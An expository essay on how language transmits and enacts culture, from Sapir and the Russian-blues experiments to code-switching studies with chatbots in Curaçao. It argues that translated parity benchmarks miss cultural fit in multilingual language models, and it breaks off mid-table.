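# Language as the medium of culture, and what it means for evaluating multilingual language models

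## In what sense does language carry culture, and how does it change it?

A multilingual language model is a computer program, trained on text, that reads and writes in many languages. Developers often test one by translating a single set of questions into each language and comparing the scores. This makes sense if languages are interchangeable codes for the same messages, a view that linguists and anthropologists have disputed for more than a century. People learn their culture (roughly, the knowledge, values and customs that people in a group learn from one another) largely by listening, talking and reading. They also show who they are by the way they talk, and sometimes change how they live together by talking differently. If so, a model could answer every translated question correctly and still handle most of its languages badly.

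The objection treats three claims as one. *Transmission* is the claim that a community uses its language to store and pass on what it knows and values. *Relativity* is the claim that the language people speak shapes how they think. *Enactment* is the claim that people produce their culture as they speak, by choosing one wording over another.

All three claims appear within two pages of a lecture that the American linguist Edward Sapir gave to a meeting of linguists and anthropologists (Sapir, 1929). He said that nobody could understand a culture by observation alone, without its language as a guide. He added that people build their "real world" largely, and unconsciously, on the language habits of their group. A page later he described pronunciations, slang and the jargon of trades as symbols of how a society is organized. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.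 The case for testing language models differently depends on transmission and enactment, but not on relativity.

### Vocabulary, literature and what a community cares about

Franz Boas, the anthropologist who taught Sapir, wanted fieldworkers to learn the language of the people they studied and to write down myths in that language. He held that any language can express any content, and he did not think that language governs culture. Where he saw an influence, it was mostly the state of the culture affecting the form of the language.

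The claim that language transmits culture usually takes the form Sapir gave it in his early work. He thought a complete vocabulary was an inventory of a people's ideas, interests and occupations. The Nootka of the Pacific coast had precise names for many sea animals. The Southern Paiute, who lived on a desert plateau, had separate terms for canyons with a creek and canyons without water. Sapir stressed interest, since people don't name a thing just because it is present in their landscape. English speakers who aren't botanists call most wild plants "weeds", while a people that lives on roots and seeds may have a word for each.

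Popular retellings exaggerated the most famous example of this kind, the many words for snow in Inuit languages, so much that many scholars of language distrusted it for decades, as Regier, Carstensen and Kemp (2016) noted in *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment*. Kemp, Vylomova and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger test in *Do Inuit languages really have many words for snow?*. They counted how often words such as "snow" or "horse" appear in each of 1,574 dictionaries that translate between English and 616 other languages. The research paper, *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages*, confirms 147 of 163 earlier claims about which languages have rich vocabularies for what. Eastern Canadian Inuktitut ranked first for snow. Scots made the top twenty, with words like *feughter*, a sudden, slight fall of snow.

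The results for rain support Sapir more than those for snow do. The top languages for snow all come from snowy places, but several of the top languages for rain come from southern Africa, where rainfall is only moderate. People who need rain talk about it when there is none. East Taa, for example, has an honorific form of address to thunder, used to ask it for rain.

Entry counts are an imprecise measure, however. They include example sentences, so "horse" may appear in an entry about something else, and a compiler who expects snow words will probably look harder for them. Kemp and colleagues call the lists a crude reflection of a culture at best and warn that they could reinforce stereotypes.

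The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o saw the transmission of culture through language as political. He described any language as "both a means of communication and a carrier of culture" (quoted in Henshaw, 2025, *Ngugi*). In a longer passage that Margulis (1996) reproduces, he argues that a language carries culture as the language of a particular community with a particular history, mainly through written and oral literature. Colonial schooling broke this connection between language and community. In *Decolonising the Mind* (1986), Ngũgĩ recalls schools that associated Kenyan languages with backwardness and punishment, so that children did their formal thinking in one language and used another at home. In 1977, after seventeen years of writing in English, he turned to Gikuyu, his mother tongue.

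Ngũgĩ's own polemic gives a good reason not to overstate the claim. He complains that European missionaries mastered African languages and put the Bible into even the smallest of them, so a language can evidently transmit whatever people say in it, including what outsiders bring. Chinua Achebe and Wole Soyinka also wrote books about African life in English. Ngũgĩ grants their talent but replies that they wrote "Afro-European" literature, a hybrid tradition. He may be right, but hybrid literature still conveys one culture in another's language. The claim holds in a more modest form. Each language has its own stock of words, stories and arguments, which reflects what its speakers have cared about, and much of that stock exists in no other language.

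### Relativity and the Russian blues

Sapir's student Benjamin Lee Whorf wrote that people dissect nature along lines laid down by their native language. Later writers distinguished a strong form of this idea, in which a language determines what its speakers can think, from a weak form, in which it only influences their perception, memory or judgement. Neither Sapir nor Whorf drew that distinction, and Sapir's view changed over time. *The immediate sources of the 'Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis'* traces his shift from seeing language as a product of culture, in 1921, to seeing it as a template for the rest of culture, in 1929.

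Few linguists now defend the strong form. Whorf's main example was Hopi, a language of Arizona. He believed it had no nouns for units of time and so gave its speakers a different conception of time. The linguist Ekkehart Malotki later studied Hopi speech and historical documents and found no evidence for this.

The weak form has better support, and its best-known modern experiment concerns the colour blue. Russian has no single word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one. Earlier studies of colour had mostly asked people to remember shades or judge which looked most alike. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that these results were banal, because people who can name a colour can remember the word as well as the image, and people who are unsure which shades are most alike may simply group them by name.

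In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) designed a task to avoid both objections. Participants saw three blue squares at once, one above and two below, and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares matched the upper one. Each trial had a right answer and required no memory, and the researchers measured how quickly participants responded. They recruited 26 native speakers of Russian and 24 of English from the Boston area, and analysed data from 21 of each. The squares came in twenty shades, ordered from light to dark. The wrong square was two shades away from the right one in the hard trials and four shades away in the easy trials.

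Everyone did 136 trials with no other task, 136 while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and 136 while holding in mind a pattern of black squares on a grid. Only afterwards did participants sort the shades into *goluboy* and *siniy*, or into light and dark blue, which gave the researchers each person's own border. The two groups put it in almost exactly the same place. These are the average response times in the hard trials, in milliseconds:

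| Second task | Russian speakers, across the border | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across the border | English speakers, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remembering a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Russian speakers were over a tenth of a second faster when the two shades had different Russian names. Rehearsing digits, which occupies a person's capacity for words, removed the advantage, but remembering a grid did not. English speakers showed no reliable advantage in any condition, and Russian speakers showed none in the easy trials. Winawer and colleagues concluded that Russian speakers draw on words while they are looking. They argued against a permanent change in the visual system because rehearsing digits could hardly have undone it.

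This result may be wrong. *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) points out that darker shades are harder to tell apart against a light background, and that the Russian speakers tested in 2007 were slow overall, which magnifies any difference between conditions. Their slower responses to dark pairs, which fell on the same side of the border, could have looked like faster responses across it. The 2020 study repeated the task with forty trials per pair of colours instead of four, and seventeen Russian speakers in Aberdeen showed no advantage at the border.

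That test was not an exact repeat, because the monitor could show only 15 of the 20 shades and the participants had been bilingual since early childhood, most of them in the Baltic states. Martinovic and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in Moscow, with people who spoke only Russian or had learned English late. These participants were faster across the border between *goluboy* and green, but again not across the one between the two blues. A difference in naming did hold up, with the Aberdeen group drawing a sharper line between *goluboy* and *siniy* than English speakers drew between light and dark blue.

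Universalists reply more broadly that all humans sort colours in much the same way. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued in 1969 that languages draw their basic colour terms from a common stock of about eleven and add them in a partly fixed order, though they allowed that Russian might have one more. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* lists three distinctions that come close to being universal: black against white, warm against cool, and red. According to *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, many of the earlier experiments on relativity also had too few participants or compared people from different cultures. Such comparisons make it hard to isolate the effect of language, since Russians and Americans, for example, differ in more than their words for blue.

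Weak relativity is a live hypothesis about small effects. Nobody should redesign a test of language models on the strength of it.

### Speaking as a social act

Enactment concerns what people do with words when they interact, and it doesn't depend on a theory of perception. Its central concept is *indexicality*, the way a linguistic form points to a social fact, such as where the speaker grew up or how she regards her listener. For example, an American who calls a fizzy drink "pop" reveals that she may come from the Midwest. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, use this example to explain the anthropologist Michael Silverstein's idea that indexical links come in orders. At the first order, the word is associated with the region, whether or not anyone is aware of it. Once people notice the association, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a piece of cultural knowledge. A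 politician from Boston can then say "pop" in Ohio to sound local, and voters there can find it ridiculous.

Penelope Eckert, a sociolinguist, added that one form usually has a range of possible meanings. A crisply pronounced final *t* in American English can suggest a schoolteacher, a British speaker, or somebody losing patience, and listeners use the speaker and the situation to decide which. The linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs showed that forms often signal social identity indirectly. Some particles at the end of a Japanese sentence convey force, and others convey gentleness. Because people expect force of men and gentleness of women, the particles come to sound male or female. Ochs saw language as both a product of culture and a way people create culture.

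In 2005 Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall drew this work together under the name *sociocultural linguistics*. They defined identity as "the social positioning of self and other" and offered five principles for studying it, which Zhou and colleagues apply to culture generally. *Emergence* means that identity forms in interaction rather than existing beforehand in the speaker. *Positionality* means that identity has several levels at once, from nationality or age, through roles that only a local community recognises, to a stance taken for a single remark. *Indexicality* is the mechanism by which language forms identity. *Relationality* means that an identity makes sense only in relation to others, as similar or different, genuine or fake, legitimate or not. *Partialness* means that any account of identity will be incomplete, since what a person does in speaking is partly deliberate, partly habit,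 and partly a matter of how others take it.

These principles are more like advice on where to look than hypotheses an experiment could refute. Pronouns of address are a test of whether that advice is useful.

### Pronouns of address, and how Swedes came to say "du"

English speakers use the same word, "you", for a child, a lover and a judge, while speakers of French, German and many other languages must choose between a familiar and a formal pronoun. In a 1960 essay, "The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity", the psychologist Roger Brown and the literary scholar Albert Gilman labelled these forms T and V, after Latin *tu* and *vos*. They found two systems in European history. In the older one, based on *power*, a superior said T and got V back, so each exchange between master and servant reaffirmed their difference in rank. In the newer one, based on *solidarity*, both people use T if they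 have something in common and V if they do not.

The two systems conflict when people are close but unequal, like parents and children, or distant and unequal, like customers and waiters. Brown and Gilman argued that solidarity had largely prevailed, though not in the same way everywhere. Among the foreign students they questioned, Germans tied T more closely to family, while the French and Italians tied it more closely to shared activity. A German could therefore master French grammar and still not know when to say *tu*.

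Choosing a form of address used to be unusually awkward in Swedish. *Du* was for family, friends and children. *Ni* should have served for everyone else, but superiors had used it for so long to address people without titles that many Swedes found it insulting. Polite speakers instead addressed a person in the third person by title and name, roughly "Would Director Andersson like some coffee?" A speaker who did not know the title had to reword the sentence so that it needed no form of address.

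During the 1960s *du* spread quickly. In 1967 Bror Rexed, the new head of the national medical board, told his staff that he would call them all *du* and hoped they would do the same. The change had begun before he spoke, but people came to associate it with him. Within a decade or so Swedes were saying *du* to nearly everyone outside the royal family.

The new form of address probably helped make Swedish society more equal, though no one can say by how much. Swedish politics had been moving towards equality for decades, so the new form was partly a result of that, and a director whom the staff call *du* can still dismiss them. But the old system made people state their rank, or reveal that they didn't know someone else's, even when ordering coffee. Dropping it removed a daily ritual of deference that was itself part of the social hierarchy.

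The later history of *ni* fits Eckert and Silverstein well. From the 1980s, some young Swedish shop assistants started saying *ni* to customers as a courtesy. Older customers often heard it as condescending, as it had been when they were young. Both generations knew the word but disagreed about what it signalled, so a reference book that gave a single Swedish rule would have been wrong for one of them.

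### One language, many cultures

None of this means that we can infer a people's culture from their language. Sapir himself pointed out that speakers of the Athabaskan languages, a closely related family, belonged to four distinct culture areas of North America. The Hupa of north-western California, who speak one of those languages, shared a way of life with their neighbours the Yurok and the Karok, whose languages are not Athabaskan. Even in the 1929 lecture, a few paragraphs after the remarks about separate worlds, Sapir observed that language develops its basic patterns more independently of the rest of culture than any other part of culture does.

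People speak English in Lagos, Glasgow and Singapore, but each city has its own laws, jokes and manners, and its own *variety* of the language (linguists' term for any distinguishable form of speech, whether a language, a dialect or a standard). Many communities use several languages, and their members may switch between them mid-sentence. What a speaker means by a word also depends on the occasion. Zhou and colleagues repeat the observation that "bird" calls up a robin in a psychology test and a turkey at an American Thanksgiving dinner.

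Zhou and colleagues report that some anthropologists have given up the concept of culture because it treats people as specimens of a group and makes outsiders of them. Sociolinguists had milder doubts of the same kind. Their early studies sorted speakers by class or gender, later ones looked for the groups that mattered locally, and still later ones treated identity as something speakers perform, partly through language. A test needs categories, so its builder has to stop questioning them at some point, but it matters that the builder knows which ones were chosen for convenience.

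### What a language model learns, and what a test of it can see

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a stretch of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or a list of customs, so the model learns these only where they help with prediction. The result is a *base model*, which continues text. If a user types a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

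Developers then train the model further on requests paired with good replies, and usually also on judgements of which of two replies is better. This step, called instruction tuning, turns a base model into the kind of assistant most people have used. It also teaches the model manners, because the people who write and rank the replies decide, knowingly or not, how direct a good answer should be and how formally the model should address a stranger.

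A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A *parity test* is a benchmark that translates the same items into several languages and compares a model's scores across them. It is a reasonable way to check whether a model does arithmetic as well in Swahili as in English.

Evaluating a multilingual model takes more than checking the accuracy of its answers to translated questions, because language both transmits and enacts culture. If the Swahili text in the training data records things that the English text leaves out, questions translated from English will miss them. A reply can also be accurate and still address a grandmother like a schoolchild. Training text contains both speech and descriptions of speech, so a model may have learned from the descriptions that Midwesterners say "pop" without having learned from their speech when to say it. Zhou and colleagues argue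 that programs that mine online discussions for cultural facts mostly collect stereotypes, because the discussions record what people believe about a group.

Strong relativity would defeat the case, because if no thought survived translation, no two language versions of a test item could test the same thing, and their results could not be compared. The weak form is irrelevant. A model that answers differently in Russian and English may simply have been trained on different content in the two languages, and its answers are not evidence of how Russian speakers see blue.

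Translating a test question can require a decision about the speakers' relationship, which a parity test doesn't measure. To put "Where do you live?" into German, a translator has to choose between the informal *du* and the formal *Sie*, and so has to imagine who is asking whom. The English question doesn't specify this, and the score won't record whether the model's reply kept to the same relationship.

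## How do multilingual people decide which language to use?

German speakers choose between *du* and *Sie*, but people who speak several languages also have to choose which language to use, often many times a day and mostly without reflection. In 1965 the American sociolinguist Joshua Fishman posed this question in the title of an essay, "Who Speaks What Language to Whom and When?" He and later writers answered it differently, and their answers are easiest to compare when applied to a single conversation.

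Imagine a student in Willemstad, the capital of the Caribbean island of Curaçao, visiting her lecturer to discuss her thesis. Both grew up speaking Papiamentu, the island's creole (a language that developed through contact between speakers of different languages), and both use Dutch and English at the university. They begin in Dutch. After ten minutes the lecturer asks what her grandmother is cooking this weekend, and they talk about stew. The student then asks for an extra week to finish a chapter. Before he can answer, an exchange student who speaks only English comes in and sits down to wait.

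### What the theories predict for the lecturer's office

Fishman's answer was the *domain*, a sphere of life such as the family or the school, in which certain people usually discuss certain topics in certain places. Each domain tends to have its own language. On this account, the two speak Dutch about the thesis because it belongs to education, and switch to Papiamentu for the stew because it belongs to the family. The prediction is strongest when person, place and topic all fit the same domain. Here the topic is home cooking but the place is an office, and Fishman's scheme doesn't specify which matters more.

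In 1959 the linguist Charles Ferguson described communities with a sharper division, which he called *diglossia*. They use a "high" variety of their language for purposes like sermons and lectures, and a "low" one for everyday talk. In Egypt, according to the encyclopedia entry *Diglossia*, a person may read a newspaper aloud in classical Arabic and discuss it in colloquial Arabic. By analogy, the student would read out a paragraph of her thesis in Dutch and discuss it in Papiamentu, even though the topic hadn't changed.

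The analogy is loose, because Ferguson used "diglossia" for two varieties of one language and Papiamentu is not a kind of Dutch. Fishman later extended the term to unrelated languages, such as Spanish and Guaraní in Paraguay. Ferguson's defining cases were Arabic, Greek, Haitian Creole and Swiss German, but Stępkowska (2012), in *Diglossia*, questions the Swiss one. German-speaking Swiss of every class speak dialect in most situations and use Standard German mainly for writing, so "low" is an odd name for the dialect. Surveys of language use may be unreliable because people can misreport what they speak. Ferguson noticed that educated Arabs often said they never used the colloquial, although they used it constantly in ordinary conversation.

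The anthropologist John Gumperz was more interested in the moment of *code-switching*, when people alternate between languages or varieties within a conversation or a sentence. He and Jan-Petter Blom studied a Norwegian village where people spoke both a local dialect and standard Norwegian. Teachers there lectured in the standard and switched to dialect when they wanted an open discussion. Gumperz called this *situational* switching, because the new variety goes with a new activity. At the council office, clerks and residents asked after each other's families in dialect and did their business in the standard, but their roles as clerk and resident didn't change. He called this *metaphorical* switching, because the dialect brought associations of home into the office. In Willemstad, a switch to English when the exchange student arrives would be situational, because the arrival changes the situation.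 Switching to Papiamentu for the stew is metaphorical, because the two are still lecturer and student but talk for a while like neighbours.

Carol Myers-Scotton, who worked mainly in East Africa, described language choice as a kind of negotiation. Each type of encounter has an expected, or *unmarked*, language, which passes without notice. A speaker who chooses a *marked* language attracts attention and proposes a different relationship. If Dutch is unmarked in a lecturer's office and a student uses Papiamentu to ask for an extra week, she is inviting the lecturer to treat her as a fellow islander. If he answers in Dutch, he has probably declined. Myers-Scotton also described encounters so unfamiliar that no language is expected, where people try one and see how it goes.

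Other accounts start from the listener. Howard Giles, a social psychologist, argued that people move towards each other's way of speaking when they want approval or easy understanding, and away from it when they want distance. The sociolinguist Allan Bell found in 1984 that New Zealand newsreaders pronounced words differently on two radio stations, although they read similar news in the same building. He concluded that speakers design their style for an audience, mostly for the person they address but also for others they know are listening. On Bell's account, the lecturer and the student may change to English once the exchange student sits down, even if neither speaks to him. Giles's account implies that it matters who speaks first. If the lecturer had greeted the student in Papiamentu, they might have discussed the whole thesis in it.

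These accounts overlap a good deal, and all of them depend on information that isn't in the words themselves. Ostapenko, Wintner and colleagues (2022), in *Speaker Information Can Guide Models to Better Inductive Biases*, measured how much this information helps. They trained a program on 56 transcribed conversations in mixed English and Spanish from Miami to predict whether the next word would be in the other language. With only the preceding dialogue, it was no more accurate than a program that always guessed the more common outcome. Adding a short description of the speakers raised accuracy by five to eight percentage points. The best descriptions began with what the speakers had in common, as Giles would expect, but they also included how often each person reported switching, which partly reveals what the program was meant to predict.

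### Four languages and a chatbot

A chatbot has no home town to suggest which language to use, and usually nobody else is listening. Under Myers-Scotton's theory, people who don't yet expect to use a particular language with chatbots would choose one based on the topic and the language the chatbot uses. If they already expect to use one because of their experience with phones and other software, they would use it whatever the topic.

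*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people choose between languages in Curaçao and Aruba, where many use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole. The Creole is called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. The two are spelled differently but sound nearly the same, and the researchers combined them as Papiamentu/o. In Curaçao's census, 79% of people gave Papiamentu as their main language at home, 8% Spanish, 8% Dutch and 4% English. Secondary schools on both islands teach in Dutch, and university teaching is in Dutch and English.

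The researchers registered four hypotheses before collecting data. They expected students to switch languages frequently with a chatbot, to write mainly in Dutch and English about university life, and to use more Papiamentu/o and Spanish when writing about local culture. They also expected students to say they were more comfortable switching languages with a person than with a chatbot.

Forty-two university students each held two five-minute typed conversations with a chatbot, the first about their studies and careers and the second about local food and customs. The chatbot opened both in English. The researchers told students that the chatbot did not know their preferred language and that they could reply in any language and switch freely. They instructed the chatbot to answer entirely in the language of the student's latest message, because *OLA* (2026) had found that models are unreliable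 at inferring the expected language. Eighteen students talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 24 to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Bush and colleagues counted a switch whenever the main language of a student's message differed from that of the student's previous message. Of the 42 students, 18 switched at least once when discussing university life and 22 when discussing food and culture. Switching was infrequent, with a median of between 0 and 1.5 switches per conversation in every group. The proportion of students who switched rose from 28% to 67% among those talking to GPT and fell from 54% to 42% among those talking to Llama. The GPT group also had more chances to switch in the second conversation because they wrote more messages, an average of 7.3 compared with 5.4 in the first. Bush and colleagues claim only partial support for their first hypothesis.

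The next table shows the average share of each student's messages in the two pairs of languages. The remaining messages were in other languages or did not fit any single language.

| Students | Dutch or English, university | Dutch or English, culture | Papiamentu/o or Spanish, university | Papiamentu/o or Spanish, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 78.1% | 67.4% | 14.9% | 23.6% |
| 18 with GPT | 91.9% | 71.9% | 2.8% | 22.4% |
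| 24 with Llama | 67.7% | 64.0% | 23.9% | 24.5% |

The overall change is in the predicted direction, but the evidence for it is weak. Researchers usually want a *p*-value below .05, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise less than one time in twenty if the topic had no effect. After correction for two comparisons, the *p*-value was .056 for the fall in Dutch and English and .081 for the rise in Papiamentu/o and Spanish.

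Nearly all of the rise came from the GPT group, while the Llama group hardly changed. In the GPT group, both changes were significant (*p* = .043 after correction), and every student whose share of Papiamentu/o and Spanish changed used more of them when the topic was culture. Bush and colleagues call this partial support for their second and third hypotheses, which is generous, since they had not planned to analyse the two groups separately.

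They found nothing clear about comfort. Students rated two opposite statements from 1 to 5, first that they felt more comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person, and then the reverse. The averages were 2.93 and 3.33. The first did not differ reliably from the neutral 3, so the fourth hypothesis failed. People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, but the two sets of answers were almost unrelated. The questions apparently did not measure a single preference, so the result is poor evidence that students were equally comfortable with both.

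### What else could explain the change of language

The culture conversation always came second. By then, students had seen the chatbot's replies, and some may have discovered that it could handle Papiamentu. Between the conversations, they had also filled in a questionnaire in a language of their choice. Either experience could have encouraged them to use more Papiamentu, regardless of the topic.

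Opening in English probably raised the amount of English in both conversations, as Giles's theory would suggest, but it cannot explain the difference between them, because both opened in English.

Each student used whichever model was available at their session, and the groups already differed in the first conversation. The Llama group wrote 24% of its messages in Papiamentu/o or Spanish, compared with 3% for the GPT group. Different kinds of students may have come to different sessions, or the students may have been reacting to different chatbots. These explanations can't be separated with this study design, so the difference is not reliable evidence about GPT or Llama. Dropout adds to the uncertainty, because only 42 of the 64 people who began the first conversation finished the study.

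Grouping Dutch and English together also makes the second hypothesis too easy to confirm. Most of these students speak Dutch at university, and most use English with AI. A student who always writes to AI in English, whatever the subject, still counts as evidence that university topics call for "Dutch and English".

Food is also an awkward topic for studying language choice. The chatbot asked students to name a dish that was popular in their culture. Someone who types only *keshi yená*, the name of a stuffed cheese dish, has written in Papiamentu but has not necessarily chosen to speak it. The researchers had a language model label each message and corrected its labels by hand, but their instructions to the model had no rule for such names. Ostapenko and colleagues were stricter, and did not count a switch at a word that could belong to either language, such as the name Maria.

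A comparison group gives the topic effect some further support. Twenty international students at an English-language medical school in Curaçao followed the same procedure with GPT. They wrote 99% of their messages in English when discussing university life and 87% when discussing food and culture, a significant drop, and the languages they used instead included Urdu and Punjabi. Topic probably has some influence, since many communities use different languages in different domains. But this group also discussed food second and had dishes to name, so the order of topics or the dish names could explain some of the drop.

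### English for the machine, Papiamentu for friends

The students' answers about their everyday habits are more striking than the effect of topic. Papiamentu/o was the main language with family for 74% of them and with friends for 83%, while Dutch was the most common at university, at 60%. For AI, 67% named English, which wasn't the most common choice in any of the human settings. Self-reports can be unreliable, as Ferguson's Arabic speakers showed, but English also dominated the conversations that Bush and colleagues recorded.

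In a survey of writers, *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), nearly half of the multilingual respondents used AI only in English, and 60% of those had never tried another language. Most participants in *RealityTest* (2026) whose main language was Hindi also used AI in English, whereas Spanish speakers used Spanish. So multilingual people don't all default to English with AI. Hindi and Spanish speakers differ in how their schools and workplaces use English, and in how well they can expect AI to understand their own language.

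People's expectations of a conversational agent affect which language they use with it, according to a 2023 study by Choi, Lee and Lee of people who mix languages in conversation. Bush and colleagues report that users in the study assumed agents were monolingual, avoided languages they did not expect an agent to handle, and changed their speech after it failed them. An exchange from Curaçao and Aruba shows how a failure can lead a user to switch languages. A student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, and the chatbot replied in Spanish. The student then switched to English to demand that it use Papiamentu.

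Among 35 students with complete answers, each extra point of self-rated familiarity with AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with 1.26 fewer language switches. The number of languages a student knew well made no difference. Bush and colleagues suggest that frequent users have learned from experience that English works better. That is plausible, but a small correlation found after the fact cannot show it. Frequent users may instead have settled into a habit.

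People also respond to the language a machine uses. In *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?*, Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) recruited 91 people in India to chat first with an English-only bot and then with one that combined English and Hindi. Unseen by the users, trained linguists translated an ordinary English chatbot's replies into the required mix. For half the participants, the second bot mixed languages in every reply. For the other half, it began in English, added a little Hindi, and went back to English if the user did not also mix languages.

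Sixty-four of the 91 participants mixed languages themselves. On a seven-point scale for human-likeness, participants rated the bots that mixed languages 5.24 and the English bot 4.39, and some explained that they talk this way with family and friends. However, participants always used the English bot first, so novelty or practice may have raised the later scores. About 13% of participants said the mixing lowered their opinion of the bot, for example because it seemed too informal.

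Geckt, Fricke and Wintner (2025), in *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs*, provide a better-controlled comparison. They asked Spanish speakers living in the United States to guide a chatbot along a route on a map, or to follow its directions, and assigned the chatbot different rules for choosing between English and Spanish. They then counted how often people changed language from one message to the next:

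| The chatbot's rule | Messages with a change of language |
|---|---|
| Answer without interference from the researchers | 6.0% |
| Answer in the language the person just used | 3.1% |
| Change language after three messages in the same one | 18.2% |
| Change language at random half the time | 20.6% |
| Answer in the language the person did not just use | 32.9% |

The last figure is partly a product of the chatbot's own rule, since a person who follows it into Spanish will find that it has gone back to English. The table still shows that similar people can look almost monolingual or thoroughly bilingual depending on how the chatbot chooses its language. The chatbot in Curaçao and Aruba followed the rule that produced the fewest language changes in the table. It greeted students in English and answered in English if they did the same, so they had no reason to switch unless they wanted to.

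Only 13 of the 479 messages in Bush and colleagues' study contained more than one language, which they connect with a general tendency for people to switch languages between typed messages rather than within them. But they had forbidden the chatbot to mix languages, and people seldom start mixing with a partner who never does. In a second experiment by Geckt and colleagues, participants produced 17 mixed noun phrases, such as *el fork*, with a chatbot that used only Spanish, and at least 58 with each version that used such phrases.

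People's choice of language also depends on their purpose in writing. *AI-Based Speaking Assistant* (2025) describes non-native speakers who typed notes to a program that helped them take part in live conversation. When explaining the reasons for a decision, they combined English with their native language in 23 of 34 inputs. Mixed inputs were on average about six times as long as those in English alone. Park, Han and colleagues (2025) observed that Korean learners of English using an AI tutor switched languages to convey cultural and emotional nuance as well as to fill vocabulary gaps. Consistent with this variety, Zhu and Zhao describe people's preferences about mixing languages with an assistant as ad hoc and hard to predict.

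### Why chatbot logs are a poor record of natural choice

Records of real conversations with language models can help developers learn which languages to support and how people combine them. These records are plentiful and unstaged, but users have already taken the model's abilities into account when choosing how to write.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. It compared the share of users who wrote mainly in English with the estimated share of the population who knew English. The share who knew English was generally larger in Europe and the Americas, while the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger in Asia, Oceania and Africa.

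They then compared each language's use with how well models answered a standard set of exam questions in it. Languages with average scores below about 65% were generally used less than a hundredth as much as English. Above that, use tended to rise with the score. African languages averaged 41% and were almost absent from the conversations.

People adapting to the chatbot would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Early chatbot users in Nairobi or Dhaka were probably more likely than their neighbours to know English. Schoolwork was also a more common use in poorer countries, and in many of them secondary schools and universities teach in English. A student there who asks a chatbot about homework in English may be choosing her language by domain, as Fishman described, just as she would with a classmate. Daepp and Slaughter say that their data cannot establish causes, and models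 have improved at many languages since 2024.

Logs are still good evidence of how people use the systems they have, but not of what they would choose if every language worked equally well. If a company took low use of Papiamentu to mean low demand, it would have little reason to improve its system's Papiamentu, which would give users another reason to write in English. But English may also have become the default language for talking to machines, in which case many people would keep using it even after systems worked as well in other languages. Daepp and Slaughter propose testing this by tracking how use of a language changes when a better model for it becomes available.

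## What should a test measure if language and culture are bound together?

Logs cannot show how well a model would serve people in the languages they would rather use, so developers need tests. Most of the existing tests were first written in English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. It counted each dataset once for every language in it, and classed 56% of these entries as translated from English, 36% as original and 8% as partly adapted. Datasets for Europe and East Asia depend most on translation. Those for sub-Saharan Africa have the largest share of original material, because several teams wrote their datasets from scratch.

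### Why equal scores can mislead

Critics of translated tests argue that what makes an answer suitable, in content and wording, depends on who is asking, where and why. Users leave much of this out, so the model has to infer it, partly from the language they use. A translated item normally keeps the English answer key, and with it whatever the English question's writers took for granted. The critics conclude that equal scores in two languages show that the model meets those writers' expectations equally well in both, but not that it serves both groups of speakers equally well.

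*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways in which cultures differ that matter to language technology. The first is *form and style*. A Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, where English speakers expect a question. The second is *common ground*, which is what people can assume that others know, such as what happens at a wedding. The third is *aboutness*, which is what people care to discuss. Researchers often use beer reviews to test whether programs can recognise opinions, but these reviews mean little in a place where nobody drinks beer. The fourth is *objectives*, or values, including the researchers' own, such as the idea that a good summary is a short one. Hershcovich and colleagues also warn against equating a language with a culture. The Nordic countries, for example, share much of their culture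 across several languages.

The second step begins with an observation about speech. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that speakers normally omit whatever seems obvious. Someone who asks when the tax year ends rarely names the country. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues had three models judge whether each of 3,580 queries, drawn from five datasets used to test language models, needed more context. All three agreed that 1,881 did, just over half. The researchers then supplied context as follow-up questions and answers, such as whether a person asking if coffee is healthy has high blood pressure. With this information, evaluators tended to agree more about which of two replies was better, and in some comparisons the winning model changed. The missing context could be anything from the user's expertise to their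 preferred reply length, so the count of 1,881 does not measure how often culture in particular matters.

How much a translated test can show depends partly on its content. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that 28% of MMLU, a widely translated collection of exam questions, requires culturally sensitive knowledge. Translation probably does less harm to the rest. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared seven tests written in the language being tested with a substitute for each. How well the substitute worked varied with the content and with how much local material the two tests shared. Equal scores on a test and its translation are therefore good evidence that a model can use general knowledge in both languages, but weak evidence about its local knowledge.

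### The error that earns full marks

Asking a model the same question in two languages has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the answer should change and whether it does. The examples in this table are adapted from questions from Mor-Lan and colleagues and from *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025).

| | The answer stayed the same | The answer changed |
|---|---|---|
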